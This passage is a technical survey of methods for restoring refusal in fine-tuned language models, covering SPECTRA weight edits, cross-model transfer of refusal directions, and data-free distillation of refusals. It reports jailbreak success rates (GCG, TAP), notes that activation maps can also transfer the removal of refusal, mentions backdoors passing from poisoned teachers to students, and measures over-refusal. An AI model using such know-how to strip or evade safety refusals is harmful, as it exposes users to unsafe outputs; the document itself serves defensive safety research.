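SPECTRA first computes the refusal direction in both models, following the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. It then uses the original model's direction, *r*, but puts it in the layer where it found the fine-tuned model's direction. In the medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, this was layer 13, one layer earlier than in the original model.

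Next, SPECTRA runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts with responses and collects the outputs *Wx* at the response tokens to find the most active output directions. As in LSSF, singular value decomposition gives these leading directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, and the projector *P* = *UU*ᵀ keeps only the part of *h* that lies along them.

The final step is the edit:

*W*′ = *W* + *α r r*ᵀ*PW*

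Multiplying both sides by *x* shows what this does to the output:

*h*′ = *Wx* + *α r r*ᵀ*PWx* = *h* + (*α r*ᵀ*Ph*) *r*

The edited matrix adds a multiple of *r* whose size depends on *r*ᵀ*Ph*. Chhabra and colleagues call this self-gating. They expect the gate value to be large for harmful prompts, whose outputs determined *P*, and close to zero for benign ones.

Suppose outputs have two entries, *r* = (0.8, 0.6), *α* = 0.5, and *P* keeps the first entry and zeroes the second. A harmful request gives *h* = (5, 1). Then *Ph* = (5, 0), the gate value is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the push is 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of *r*. The new output is (5, 1) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.6, 2.2), and the amount of *r* in it rises from 4.6 to 6.6.

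A benign request gives *h* = (0, 5), so *Ph* = (0, 0) and the edit does not change the output. The output contains 0.6 × 5 = 3 units of *r*, so the simpler edit without *P* would have added another 1.5, pushing the output towards refusal.

### Which model's direction to use

To choose a direction, Chhabra and colleagues compared several on the medical Llama-2 model, using the simpler edit, without *P*. They measured safety mainly with GCG, the automated text-search attack, which succeeded against this model 31% of the time before the edit. The success rate fell to 4% with the original model's direction in layer 13, and to 25% with the fine-tuned model's own direction in the same layer.

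Against an attack that varies how the model samples its answers, the original model's direction did better than the fine-tuned model's only without the chat template. With the template, the original's direction raised the attack's success rate from 1.4% to 2.8%, while the fine-tuned model's raised it to 2.0%. Without the template, the original's direction lowered the rate from 18.4% to 10.8%, and the fine-tuned model's lowered it to 16.4%.

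After medical fine-tuning, layer 13 wrote roughly a quarter less along each of the two directions on harmful prompts. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own output weights. Earlier layers were passing it a weaker signal, and the edit compensates for that without reversing the changes that caused it.

At the last token before the answer, the gate value separated harmful from harmless prompts strongly with the original model's direction but only weakly with the fine-tuned model's. The team concludes that this stronger separation explains the advantage of the original's direction.

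The explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because the two directions came from different token positions as well as different models. The original model's direction came from the last template token, where the gate was also most selective, while the fine-tuned model's came from four tokens earlier. Computing both directions at the last token would show which difference matters. The team also measured the gate with *P* in place, but the attack results they wanted to explain came from the edit without *P*.

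The choice of layer mattered almost as much as the choice of direction. Moving the original's direction from layer 13 to layer 14, where it had been found, raised the GCG success rate from 4% to 20%. The comparison used only one model, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

### Results on five fine-tuned models

Chhabra and colleagues applied the full method to three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and two of Gemma-2-9B-it. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair, under GCG and on harmful requests from each model's field. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions that the model refused.

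| Model | GCG attack | Requests from its field | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

SPECTRA made both Gemma models much safer. The results for Llama-2 were weaker, and the finance version improved little on finance requests. TAP, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, stopped working on all three Llama-2 models, but its success rate on the finance Gemma model rose from 8% to 10%.

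The models kept their specialised skills. The edit did not change either medical model's scores on two medical question sets. Scores on legal and financial tests rose or fell by about 3 points at most. The largest loss in general ability was in the finance Gemma model, which fell from 91% to 86% on a test of yes/no questions. On a test of long conversations, some scores rose or fell by more than 10 points with no clear pattern, but the models did poorly on that test even before the edit.

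The edit strengths are hard to interpret. In both Gemma models, *α* was 0.01 for the attention matrix and zero for the MLP matrix. If *r* had length 1, the edit would change the amount of *r* in the attention matrix's output by roughly 1%, which seems far too little to cut the GCG success rate from 66% to 1%. But *r* may be the unscaled difference of means, in which case the size of the edit also grows with the square of *r*'s length.

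### Does the gate stay closed for harmless requests?

The case for SPECTRA depends on the claim that benign outputs have gate values near zero. The identity does not prove this, because it follows from algebra alone and holds for any projector, including one built from random directions.

In the two-number example, a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller might give *h* = (4, 2). The question is legitimate but shares vocabulary and subject matter with harmful requests. Its gate value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the edit pushes it towards refusal almost as strongly as it pushes the harmful request.

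Although SPECTRA's projector is called "low-rank", it kept between half and three quarters of the available dimensions in every model. Since *P* is symmetric, *r*ᵀ*Ph* equals (*Pr*)ᵀ*h*, so the gate depends only on how much the output points along the vector *Pr*. If *r* lies within the retained dimensions, *Pr* equals *r* and SPECTRA is identical to the simpler edit. The more dimensions *P* keeps, the closer the two edits are likely to be.

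Many of the retained directions probably matter for ordinary text too. The projector comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studied what such directions do in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing just the leading direction computed from harmful prompts lowered the model's average accuracy on six general tasks from 58% to 38%. Wei and colleagues therefore also used ordinary instructions to separate out the directions that mattered mainly for safety, which SPECTRA does not do.

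The paper's own measurements partly support the gate. For the original's direction, the gate separated harmful from harmless prompts at the last token before the answer, where the first word is predicted. Four tokens earlier, it barely distinguished them. Like the over-refusal scores, this test used harmless prompts from Alpaca, so it doesn't resolve the earlier problem with requests that only look harmful.

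The probe of Cao and colleagues had that problem mainly when applied just before the answer. At the last token of the request, it flagged only 1% to 6% of OR-Bench's hard set, but it detected only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Running SPECTRA on OR-Bench and XSTest would directly test whether it has the same problem.

On the same five models, Chhabra and colleagues found that SPECTRA raised over-refusal by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ROSI and 20.1 for *Steer2Edit* (2026), which makes rank-one edits to individual components according to their importance. The comparison omits how safe the other methods made the models, and it omits the simpler edit in a single layer. That edit lowered the GCG success rate on the medical Llama-2 model to 4%, slightly better than SPECTRA's 6%. If it also caused little over-refusal, the projector would be unnecessary.

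*AlphaSteer* (2025) protects harmless requests more directly. It trains a matrix that turns activations into a push towards refusal, and constrains that push to be close to zero on activations from a set of harmless requests. Responses to harmless requests should therefore change little, at least when the requests are similar to those in the set. However, the method needs training and changes activations while the model runs.

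### What the edits need, and whether they last

Both ROSI and SPECTRA need harmful prompts, but no person has to write example answers. ROSI needs very few prompts. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one harmful and one harmless prompt were enough to raise the share of safe answers from 89.8% to 99.1%. SPECTRA uses 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts for its direction. It also uses example answers, because the dataset for *P*, which Wei and colleagues compiled, pairs harmful instructions with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. SPECTRA still fits grade 4, because the clinic company could have its original model write such refusals.

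SPECTRA also requires the original model, and *r* must have the same number of entries as each of the target's token vectors. A later section covers ways to transfer a direction between different architectures.

Further fine-tuning can weaken the effect of such an edit even if it leaves the edit in place. Glass and colleagues used the simple strengthening formula to make five models answer more briefly, then fine-tuned all their weights on general instructions. On average, the models kept 73% of the reduction in length, but one model's answers returned to their original length. In every run, training reversed less than 1% of the edit. They did not test strengthened refusal. If it behaves the same way, finding the edit intact in the weights would not show that the model still refuses, so the company would have to repeat its safety tests after each round of training.

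## Models that do not share a starting point

Adding a safety vector requires models with a common ancestor. Suppose instead that the clinic company has built its medical model on one developer's chat model and wants to copy refusal from a chat model that another developer trained from scratch. The two models may differ in number of layers and in width (the number of entries in each token vector). Even if their shapes match, adding one model's weight changes to the other usually fails.

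### Why the weights do not line up

Take a small network that adds the outputs of two neurons:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(2*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network, with weights (2, −1), computes the same function as one with weights (−1, 2), which has the same neurons in the opposite order. Training doesn't favor either order, so two separately trained networks can easily end up with different ones.

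Now suppose fine-tuning changes the first network's weights by (+1, 0), to (3, −1). Its output for *x* = 1 rises from 2 to 3, and its output for *x* = −1 stays at 1. Adding the same (+1, 0) to the swapped network gives weights of (0, 2). Its output for *x* = 1 then stays at 2 instead of rising to 3, and its output for *x* = −1 falls from 1 to 0. Adding (0, +1) to the swapped network would produce the intended change.

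This property is called permutation symmetry. In a larger network, a permutation matrix *P* reorders the neurons of one layer, and the next layer reverses the reordering:

*W*₁′ = *PW*₁, *W*₂′ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ

An update to the first layer has to change in the same way, from Δ*W*₁ to *P*Δ*W*₁. Subliminal learning, covered in a later section, also depends on shared weights.

### Matching neurons before adding the update

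If two models differed only in the order of their neurons, finding *P* would solve the problem. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, use this idea to move fine-tuning from one release of a model to the next. Their method, TransFusion, searches for the reordering that makes the old release's weights most similar to the new one's. Finding the best reordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so it solves one layer at a time and repeats until the matching settles. It then applies the reordering, *π*, to the fine-tuning change *τ*:

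updated weights = new release + *α* *π*(*τ*)

Attention layers consist of several heads that work separately, and mixing neurons from different heads would change what the layer computes. TransFusion therefore first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which don't depend on the order of neurons within a head. It then matches the neurons within each pair.

The team tested this on two versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with the same architecture but different training data. Without fine-tuning, the new version classified 49.0% of satellite images correctly. Adding the old version's weight change directly lowered this accuracy by 7.6 points, but adding the change after reordering it raised accuracy by 5.0 points. On photographs of house numbers, the direct addition lowered accuracy by 22.0 points and the reordered one raised it by 3.6.

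Reordering clearly helps, but the old version scored well above 95% on both tasks after fine-tuning, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning is still lost. A likely reason is that separately trained models differ in more than the order of their neurons. TransFusion needs only weights, which puts it in grade 1, but it requires both models to have the same shape. Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on image and text classification, not refusal, so applying it to refusal is an extrapolation.

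### Moving a LoRA update between different shapes

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, try to move a LoRA update between models of different shapes, again using only weights. For each weight matrix, Cross-LoRA first finds the leading directions of the source and target base models with a truncated singular value decomposition:

*W*ₛ ≈ *U*ₛ*Σ*ₛ*V*ₛᵀ, *W*ₜ ≈ *U*ₜ*Σ*ₜ*V*ₜᵀ

It then looks for a matrix *P* that brings the source's output directions as close as possible to the target's, by minimising the squared difference between *PU*ₛ and *U*ₜ. The aligned directions are *Ũ* = *PU*ₛ, and the same step for the input directions gives *Ṽ*. Finally, it projects the source's LoRA update onto them:

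Δ*W*ₜ = *Ũ*(*Ũ*ᵀΔ*W*ₛ*Ṽ*)*Ṽ*ᵀ

The alignment step achieves less than it appears to. The columns of *U*ₛ are perpendicular and have length 1, so choosing *P* = *U*ₜ*U*ₛᵀ makes *PU*ₛ exactly equal to *U*ₜ, whatever the two models have learned. The formula then keeps only the part of the source update that lies along the target's leading directions. In the two-neuron example, it would turn (+1, 0) into (0.2, −0.4), but the swapped network needs (0, +1). The formula also requires source and target matrices of the same size, but the four models in the experiments all have different widths, so the team must have used a variant of it.

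The table gives accuracy on two of the four multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base model, then the model with a transferred LoRA, then the model with a LoRA trained on it directly.

| Target model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% / 70.7% / 70.8% | 56.6% / 56.7% / 60.9% |
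| Gemma-2-2B | 71.4% / 75.2% / 73.6% | 52.5% / 52.5% / 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3% / 81.3% / 81.7% | 60.4% / 60.3% / 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4% / 73.7% / 74.6% | 49.8% / 50.0% / 51.8% |

Across the four tests, the transferred update changed accuracy by less than half a point in 13 of 16 cases. Two ARC-Challenge results account for most of the average gain. The paper reports that gain as 0.85% of the base score, compared with 0.98% for direct training, but its individual results average 0.67% for transfer and 1.32% for direct training. Simply resizing the LoRA matrices did almost as well as Cross-LoRA on the easier ARC questions, but not on the harder ones.

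Xia and colleagues did not test refusal, so claiming that Cross-LoRA can transfer it would be an extrapolation. Results this close to zero give that claim little support.

*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) prepares for the transfer during training. It freezes the leading directions of each source matrix and trains only how strongly the model uses them, so it can't transfer an ordinary LoRA that has already been trained. It then projects the update onto the target's directions, but only in layers where the two models' directions overlap enough. The main experiments transfer artistic styles between versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In one comparison, the transferred adapter scored about as well as a directly trained one (0.332 against 0.331 on a measure of image quality). Using LoRA-X for refusal would also be an extrapolation.

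### Maps between activation spaces

Activations are easier to compare than weights, because one can give both models the same text and record what each produces. If *h*ₛ(*x*) and *h*ₜ(*x*) are the source's and target's activations on input *x*, the simplest useful map between them is

*h*ₜ(*x*) ≈ *A* *h*ₛ(*x*) + *p*

Here *A* is a matrix and *p* is a fixed offset, both fitted on many inputs. *A* does not have to be square, so the models can have different widths. A refusal direction is the difference between two average activations, so the offset cancels and the transferred direction is *A* times the original. It can then be applied in the target model like a direction computed from that model's own activations.

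In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that such a map exists between models with the same training data and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They fitted maps between Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B using ten million tokens of general text, adding chat conversations for the instruction-tuned versions. On most of the multiple-choice tests, directions mapped from the small model changed the large model's answers in much the same way as the large model's own directions did.

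According to Bello and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) mainly used a nonlinear network as the map and got mixed or negative results with a linear one. Oozeer and colleagues also fitted the map on the same data they used to compute the directions.

That choice of data makes success harder to interpret, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can learn where the target model represents each kind. It can then reconstruct the target's own refusal direction with little input from the source. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests for this by restricting the map to a rotation, which has far less freedom to construct a new direction. It reports that refusal still transfers from attention-based models to state-space models, which process text through a running summary instead of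 attention.

### Fitting the map on benign text

Another way to avoid the problem is to fit the map without any harmful text. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, did this to carry safety directions from language models into image and video generators. They computed the direction in the source model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a city sidewalk with a bloodied corpse in the same place. They then fitted the map on 27,000 benign texts, mostly encyclopedia passages and image captions, and rescaled the result:

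*v*ₜ = *β* ‖*v*ₛ‖ · *Av*ₛ / ‖*Av*ₛ‖

The double bars mean length, and *β* is the typical size of the target's activations on the benign texts divided by the typical size of the source's. To build the direction, the team runs unsafe text through the source but not the target, so the whole procedure belongs in grade 4.

The source models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. A direction from Llama reduced the share of unsafe images produced by the generator Flux1-Schnell from 30.7% to 11.0% when transferred with a regularised linear map, and to 3.8% with a rotation. A direction computed in the generator itself, using unsafe prompts, reduced the share to 8.5%, while a random direction reduced it only to 28.1%.

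On other generators, however, the random control direction also lowered the rate of unsafe images, from 30.4% to 17.1% on Z-Image-Turbo and from 38.4% to 22.2% on Qwen-Image. Part of the improvement on these models may therefore come from disturbing them in any direction. The rotation reduced the rate to 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo, but it more than doubled FID, a measure of how far the images depart from a reference set, from 31.7 to 73.5.

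Poppi and colleagues steered the text encoder in every generator, which is the part that turns the prompt into vectors, so the maps connect two models that process text. The result concerns harmlessness rather than refusal, because a generator that produces a milder picture has not refused the prompt.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also fitted their map on benign inputs but used only chat models. They studied tool calls, which are commands to outside software, such as one that filters job applicants. A model can refuse in words and still issue a harmful command. They computed a direction for unsafe calls in a small model, mapped it to a larger model of the same family, and subtracted it from the larger model's activations.

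Directions from the 8-billion-parameter versions reduced the rate of unsafe calls by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 in Ministral-3-14B. The team could not choose a strength for Qwen3.5-27B, because it made no relevant calls in the tests used to set one. Random directions changed the larger models' rates by less than 2 points, and scores on legitimate tool use changed by less than 3. The size of the effect depended heavily on which language model judged the responses, with reductions for Llama-3.1-70B ranging from 12 to 39 points. Choosing the strength required sending harmful requests to the target model, although fitting the map did not.

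### Which prompts the map needs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested directly whether benign text is enough to carry refusal. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and changed only the prompts on which they fitted the map. They added each carried direction to the target's activations and counted how many harmless requests it then refused. Recovery compares this increase with the increase from the target's own direction:

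recovery = (refusal with carried direction − refusal with none) / (refusal with own direction − refusal with none)

The table gives the averages over 100 pairs of models.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% |
| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
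| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless prompts from the datasets behind the direction | 102% |
| No map (random direction) | 1% |

Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless prompts were enough to reach 102% recovery. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 such runs, and the lowest was 44%. The map does not require labels showing which prompts are harmful.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the refusal direction the map's training prompts cover. Suppose activations have two entries, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the training prompts vary only in the first entry. The prompts then provide no information about how to map the second entry, and regularisation sets its contribution to zero. The map transfers only (0.6, 0), so the coverage is 0.6. They calculated coverage for each real map without using any labels from the target, and it tracked recovery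 across more than 16,000 runs. Mathematics problems vary in few of the ways that matter for refusal, general questions vary in some of them, and harmful prompts vary in nearly all.

This makes the practical benefit for refusal smaller than one might infer from the 102%. Anyone who can run 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts through the target can compute its refusal direction by subtracting one average from the other. Armstrong and colleagues make this point and treat the transfer of refusal mainly as evidence that the models represent it in corresponding ways.

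A refusal direction carried over from another model could still be useful if the target's own direction had deteriorated, as SPECTRA's results suggest can happen. However, the map is fitted on the target's current activations, so it learns to predict them with any damage included. If the fitting data has good coverage, the carried direction should approach the target's current direction rather than the one it had before fine-tuning. Nobody has tested this on a model with weakened refusal.

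Mistral-7B is the study's closest case to a model without refusal, and its results are discouraging. It refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, and its own refusal direction made it refuse just 20% of harmless ones. The team left it out of the refusal averages as a target because that effect was too small to compare with. The results therefore show that a map can trigger refusal in models that already have it, but not whether it can add refusal to a model that lacks it.

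### From activations back to weights

The activation methods so far have to intervene every time the model runs. ARIADNE, introduced by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, turns a mapped activation change into a permanent weight update. It runs the source before and after fine-tuning on a set of calibration inputs and records how the activations changed in each block. A rotation *Q*, fitted on the two base models' activations, converts this change into the target's coordinates:

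*D* = (*S*_tuned − *S*_base)*Q*

ARIADNE then looks for the weight change that would produce *D* in the target. If *H* holds the inputs to the last MLP matrix in a block, it chooses Δ*W* to minimise

‖*H*Δ*W* − *D*‖² + *λ*‖Δ*W*‖²

The second term keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution and needs no gradient-based training, but it needs calibration inputs that suit the behaviour. For refusal, these would presumably have to include harmful prompts.

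ARIADNE transferred instruction-following from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised the larger model's average score from 25.4% to 43.5%, above the smaller source's 31.9%. In the opposite direction, the smaller model's score rose from 19.5% to 30.6%, compared with 43.8% for the source. Two methods that convert the weight change itself reached about 32% and 26%. Such maps can also transfer the removal of refusal. This study and the one by Bello and colleagues tested only the removal of refusal, so restoring it with ARIADNE remains an extrapolation.

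### What decides whether a transfer works

A large size gap between models did little to weaken the transfer of refusal when the map's training prompts included harmful ones. A refusal direction mapped from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Transferring a whole skill may depend more on size. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer of mathematical reasoning into the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to that model's limited capacity.

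The evidence on model families is less consistent. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes each model's directions by their similarity to its activations on 300 shared prompts. Across ten kinds of behaviour, the directions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical. Gemma's similarity to the other four was only 0.19. Transferred refusal directions raised refusal by up to 46 percentage points.

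Armstrong and colleagues report an average recovery of 102% both within and between families, with three Gemma models among the targets. Gemma's poor match therefore probably reflects the method or the choice of prompts and layers more than a basic difference in Gemma. Other failures remain unexplained. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed (2026) in which a misalignment direction transferred between families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a refusal direction from models that fill in hidden tokens, rather than writing tokens in order, had no measurable effect on models outside that class.

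Layers need to be matched only roughly. In tests on image models, pairing each block with its neighbour lowered ARIADNE's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points, whereas reversing the order of the blocks lowered it by 7 to 8 points and removed most of the gain. Matching by relative depth is a reasonable default, but PRISM's largest reduction came from transferring a direction from layer 26 of 32 to layer 78 of 80. Cross-LoRA pairs matrices by name, so layer 10 is paired with layer 10 even if one model is much deeper.

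Bello and colleagues include a shared tokenizer in their hypothesis and name tokenizer differences as a major obstacle to transfer between model families. Armstrong and colleagues use only the activation at each prompt's last token, while Poppi and colleagues average activations over all of a prompt's tokens. Both methods avoid having to match tokens between the two models, which is still necessary for maps that pair activations token by token.

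## Generating the inputs for distillation

Distillation doesn't require lining up two models' weights or activations, but both models need inputs to respond to, and the clinic company has no safety prompts. Researchers have looked for ways to generate suitable inputs from the teacher itself, starting with image classifiers.

### Synthesized images

An image classifier gives each picture a probability for every class it knows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, copied such classifiers without using any real pictures. They kept the teacher fixed and trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The generator learned to make images that the teacher put confidently in one class and that strongly activated the teacher's internal features. To keep it from producing the same few classes over and over, the team also maximised the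 entropy

*H* = −Σ *p̄ₖ* log *p̄ₖ*

where *p̄ₖ* is the teacher's average probability for class *k* over a batch of images. *H* is largest when all the classes are equally common. On handwritten digits, a student trained on the generated images reached 98.2% accuracy, close to the teacher's 98.9%. A student trained on random noise reached 88.0%.

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) used no generator. It started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the teacher classified the image as a chosen class. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, a student trained with this method alone reached 13.6% accuracy, little better than guessing. The teacher classified the images with high confidence, but they looked nothing like its training data. Smoothing the images and matching their activations in the teacher to averages and variances stored during its training raised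 the student's accuracy to 91.4%. Favouring images on which teacher and student disagreed raised it to 93.3%, compared with 95.4% for the teacher.

Neither technique carries over directly to language models. Text is made of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. Language models also lack the layers that store those averages and variances, as Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras point out in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024). But a language model needs no separate generator, because it can already write text that resembles its training data.

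### Text from a bare start

In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) used this ability to repair models after quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. They had the original model generate 100,000 texts, each continuing from a random first token for up to 1,024 tokens. They then trained the quantized copy to match the original's probabilities on these texts. Always taking the most likely next token made the text repetitive, so they did this only for the first three to five tokens and sampled the rest.

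Generated text worked better than real text. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in one low-precision format, average accuracy on eight reasoning tests was 63.1% with generated text, 61.5% with web pages and 58.1% with Wikipedia articles. The original model scored 66.2%.

Williams and colleagues generated text by giving the model only the token that marks the beginning of a text. They used 128 generated texts for calibration rather than to train a student. In calibration, a compression method runs the model on sample text to decide how to round or remove weights. The generated text did at least as well as other synthetic data in 17 of 20 comparisons. It usually beat real text on the three smaller models, while real text did slightly better on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

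This kind of text is unsuitable for transferring refusal because it contains no requests to refuse. The samples that Williams and colleagues print include a blog post about peanut butter and an advertisement for a car dealer. Both teams measured language modelling or task accuracy and did not test refusal. Liu and colleagues left chat models to future work.

### Requests from an empty template

A chat model receives each request inside a template, with one marker that opens the user's turn and others that close it and open the assistant's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Magpie* that an aligned model given only the opening marker writes a plausible user request. They then send this request back to the model in the full template and record the answer. The procedure needs no example questions, so it belongs in grade 2.

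Magpie works even on models trained to predict only the answers in their alignment data. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models memorised what requests look like anyway. They generated 3 million conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for about $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version, for about $1.10 per thousand.

To test the data, they trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 of the larger model's conversations. The resulting model refused 80% of harmful requests in one benchmark and 80% of jailbreaks, compared with 85% and 93% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two models wrongly refused harmless requests about equally often (52% and 54%) on a test designed to provoke such refusals.

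These results suggest that a good deal of refusal can transfer this way, which is more surprising because the team kept only the longest answers and so probably removed many refusals. But the paper doesn't report refusal scores for the base model before training, so it is unclear how much of the 80% came from the generated conversations.

### How many refusals the data contain

The student's training data includes a refusal from the teacher only when a generated request calls for one. Suppose the clinic company generates 100,000 requests, 0.5% of them are harmful, and its original chat model refuses all the harmful ones. The company then has 500 refusals, or 25 for each kind of harm if the harmful requests cover 20 kinds equally.

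Xu and colleagues measured the harmful share with the automated judge Llama Guard 2. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of flagged conversations per 100,000:

| Kind of harm | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice (medical, legal, financial) | 636 | 446 |
| Non-violent crimes | 73 | 49 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 38 | 14 |
| Intellectual property | 26 | 74 |
| Privacy | 22 | 15 |
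| Sexual content | 9 | 11 |
| Sex-related crimes | 3 | 2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2 | 4 |
| Violent crimes | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 1 | 1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 62 | 36 |
| Total | 873 | 653 |

The totals are above the 500 in the illustration, but most of the flagged conversations involve specialised advice. Excluding that category leaves 237 and 207, less than half the illustration's figure, and these are spread very unevenly. If one request in 100,000 concerns violent crime, a set of 100,000 requests has about a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of containing none.

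The table counts conversations that the judge flagged for unsafe requests or unsafe answers, not refusals. In many of the specialised-advice cases, the model gave the advice. The judge may also have marked a conversation as safe when the model properly refused a harmful request, so the true number of refusals could be higher or lower.

One remedy is to generate more requests. Getting 25 about violent crime would take about 2.5 million attempts, which would cost around $300 with the smaller model at the team's prices. The company could then throw away most of the harmless requests, but it would need some way to find the harmful ones. The extra requests would also probably be as plainly worded as the rest, with few of the disguises people use in jailbreaks.

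More generated text does not always make a better student. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on text from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its writing is as scored by another model, was 25.2 with 300 million tokens and 44.5 with 500 million, even though the larger set contained the smaller one. They attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher's finished texts and the half-finished ones the student works from when it writes. Diffusion models write by filling in hidden tokens, so ordinary chat models may behave differently.

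### Steering generation towards risky topics

The company could also generate requests about the topics it cares about. Xu and colleagues did this for mathematics and programming by adding a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described an assistant for the subject and the questions its users ask. Their original data had few reasoning problems. Adding 150,000 problems generated this way raised the student's accuracy on school mathematics from 47.9% to 63.1%.

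A system prompt describing an assistant whose users ask about drug doses might fill gaps in refusal in the same way. Xu and colleagues did not try risky topics, and an aligned model might avoid writing openly harmful requests.

Starting from a few seed examples in each category would guarantee that every category appears, but the requests within a category may be too similar. Xu and colleagues compared their method, Magpie, with Self-Instruct, which has a model write new requests based on human-written ones. A student trained on 100,000 Self-Instruct conversations won 5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and one trained on as many Magpie conversations from the same Llama model won 21%. The team found that the seeds' patterns had limited the variety of the Self-Instruct requests. This test measured general helpfulness, but a student that sees only a few phrasings of a harmful request could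 plausibly fail to recognize others.

The disagreement term from the image work suggests a way to find useful requests without naming any categories. The company could run its original model and its medical model on a large set of generated requests and keep those where the two models' opening words differ most. Requests that only the original refuses should rank high, but so might ordinary medical questions, because fine-tuning was supposed to change those answers. None of these studies tests this method for refusal. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also found that, in image models, synthesized inputs can carry hidden backdoors from teacher to student.

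### Completing the set

The source model must also refuse the harmful requests chosen for distillation. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how often it fails to do so. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. The model served as its own teacher. It responded to harmful requests that had an instruction to refuse added to them, and was then trained on the resulting refusals with that instruction removed from the requests.

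*ThinkSafe* (2026) introduced this recipe. It assumes that the model still has some knowledge of safety from earlier training, which may not be true of a base model. A model weakened by benign fine-tuning is a better candidate, since Cao and colleagues' probes could usually still detect harmful requests in such models. The clinic company could also use its original chat model to write the refusals.

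To get varied requests, López-Ávila and colleagues divided politics into subtopics, listed several points for each, and generated 40,293 harmful requests of different lengths in the voices of 38 personas. WildGuard, an automated judge, then checked whether each answer was a refusal.

With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) produced no accepted refusal. A pipeline that discards failures would silently drop these requests, which may well be the ones the model most needs training on. The team retried failed requests with up to four rounds of resampling and stronger instructions, which left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal in the resulting build. An alternative that required less compute was to attach a general refusal borrowed from another request.

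It is less clear that filling the gap improves the model. López-Ávila and colleagues present the retries as a way to keep difficult examples in the training set, and they do not claim that any of their strategies for handling failures produced the best final results.

### The cost in false refusals

Training on the completed set of refusals, with no harmless examples, raised refusal of harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also made the model safer on topics it had not trained on. The average rate of unsafe answers on three broad benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%.

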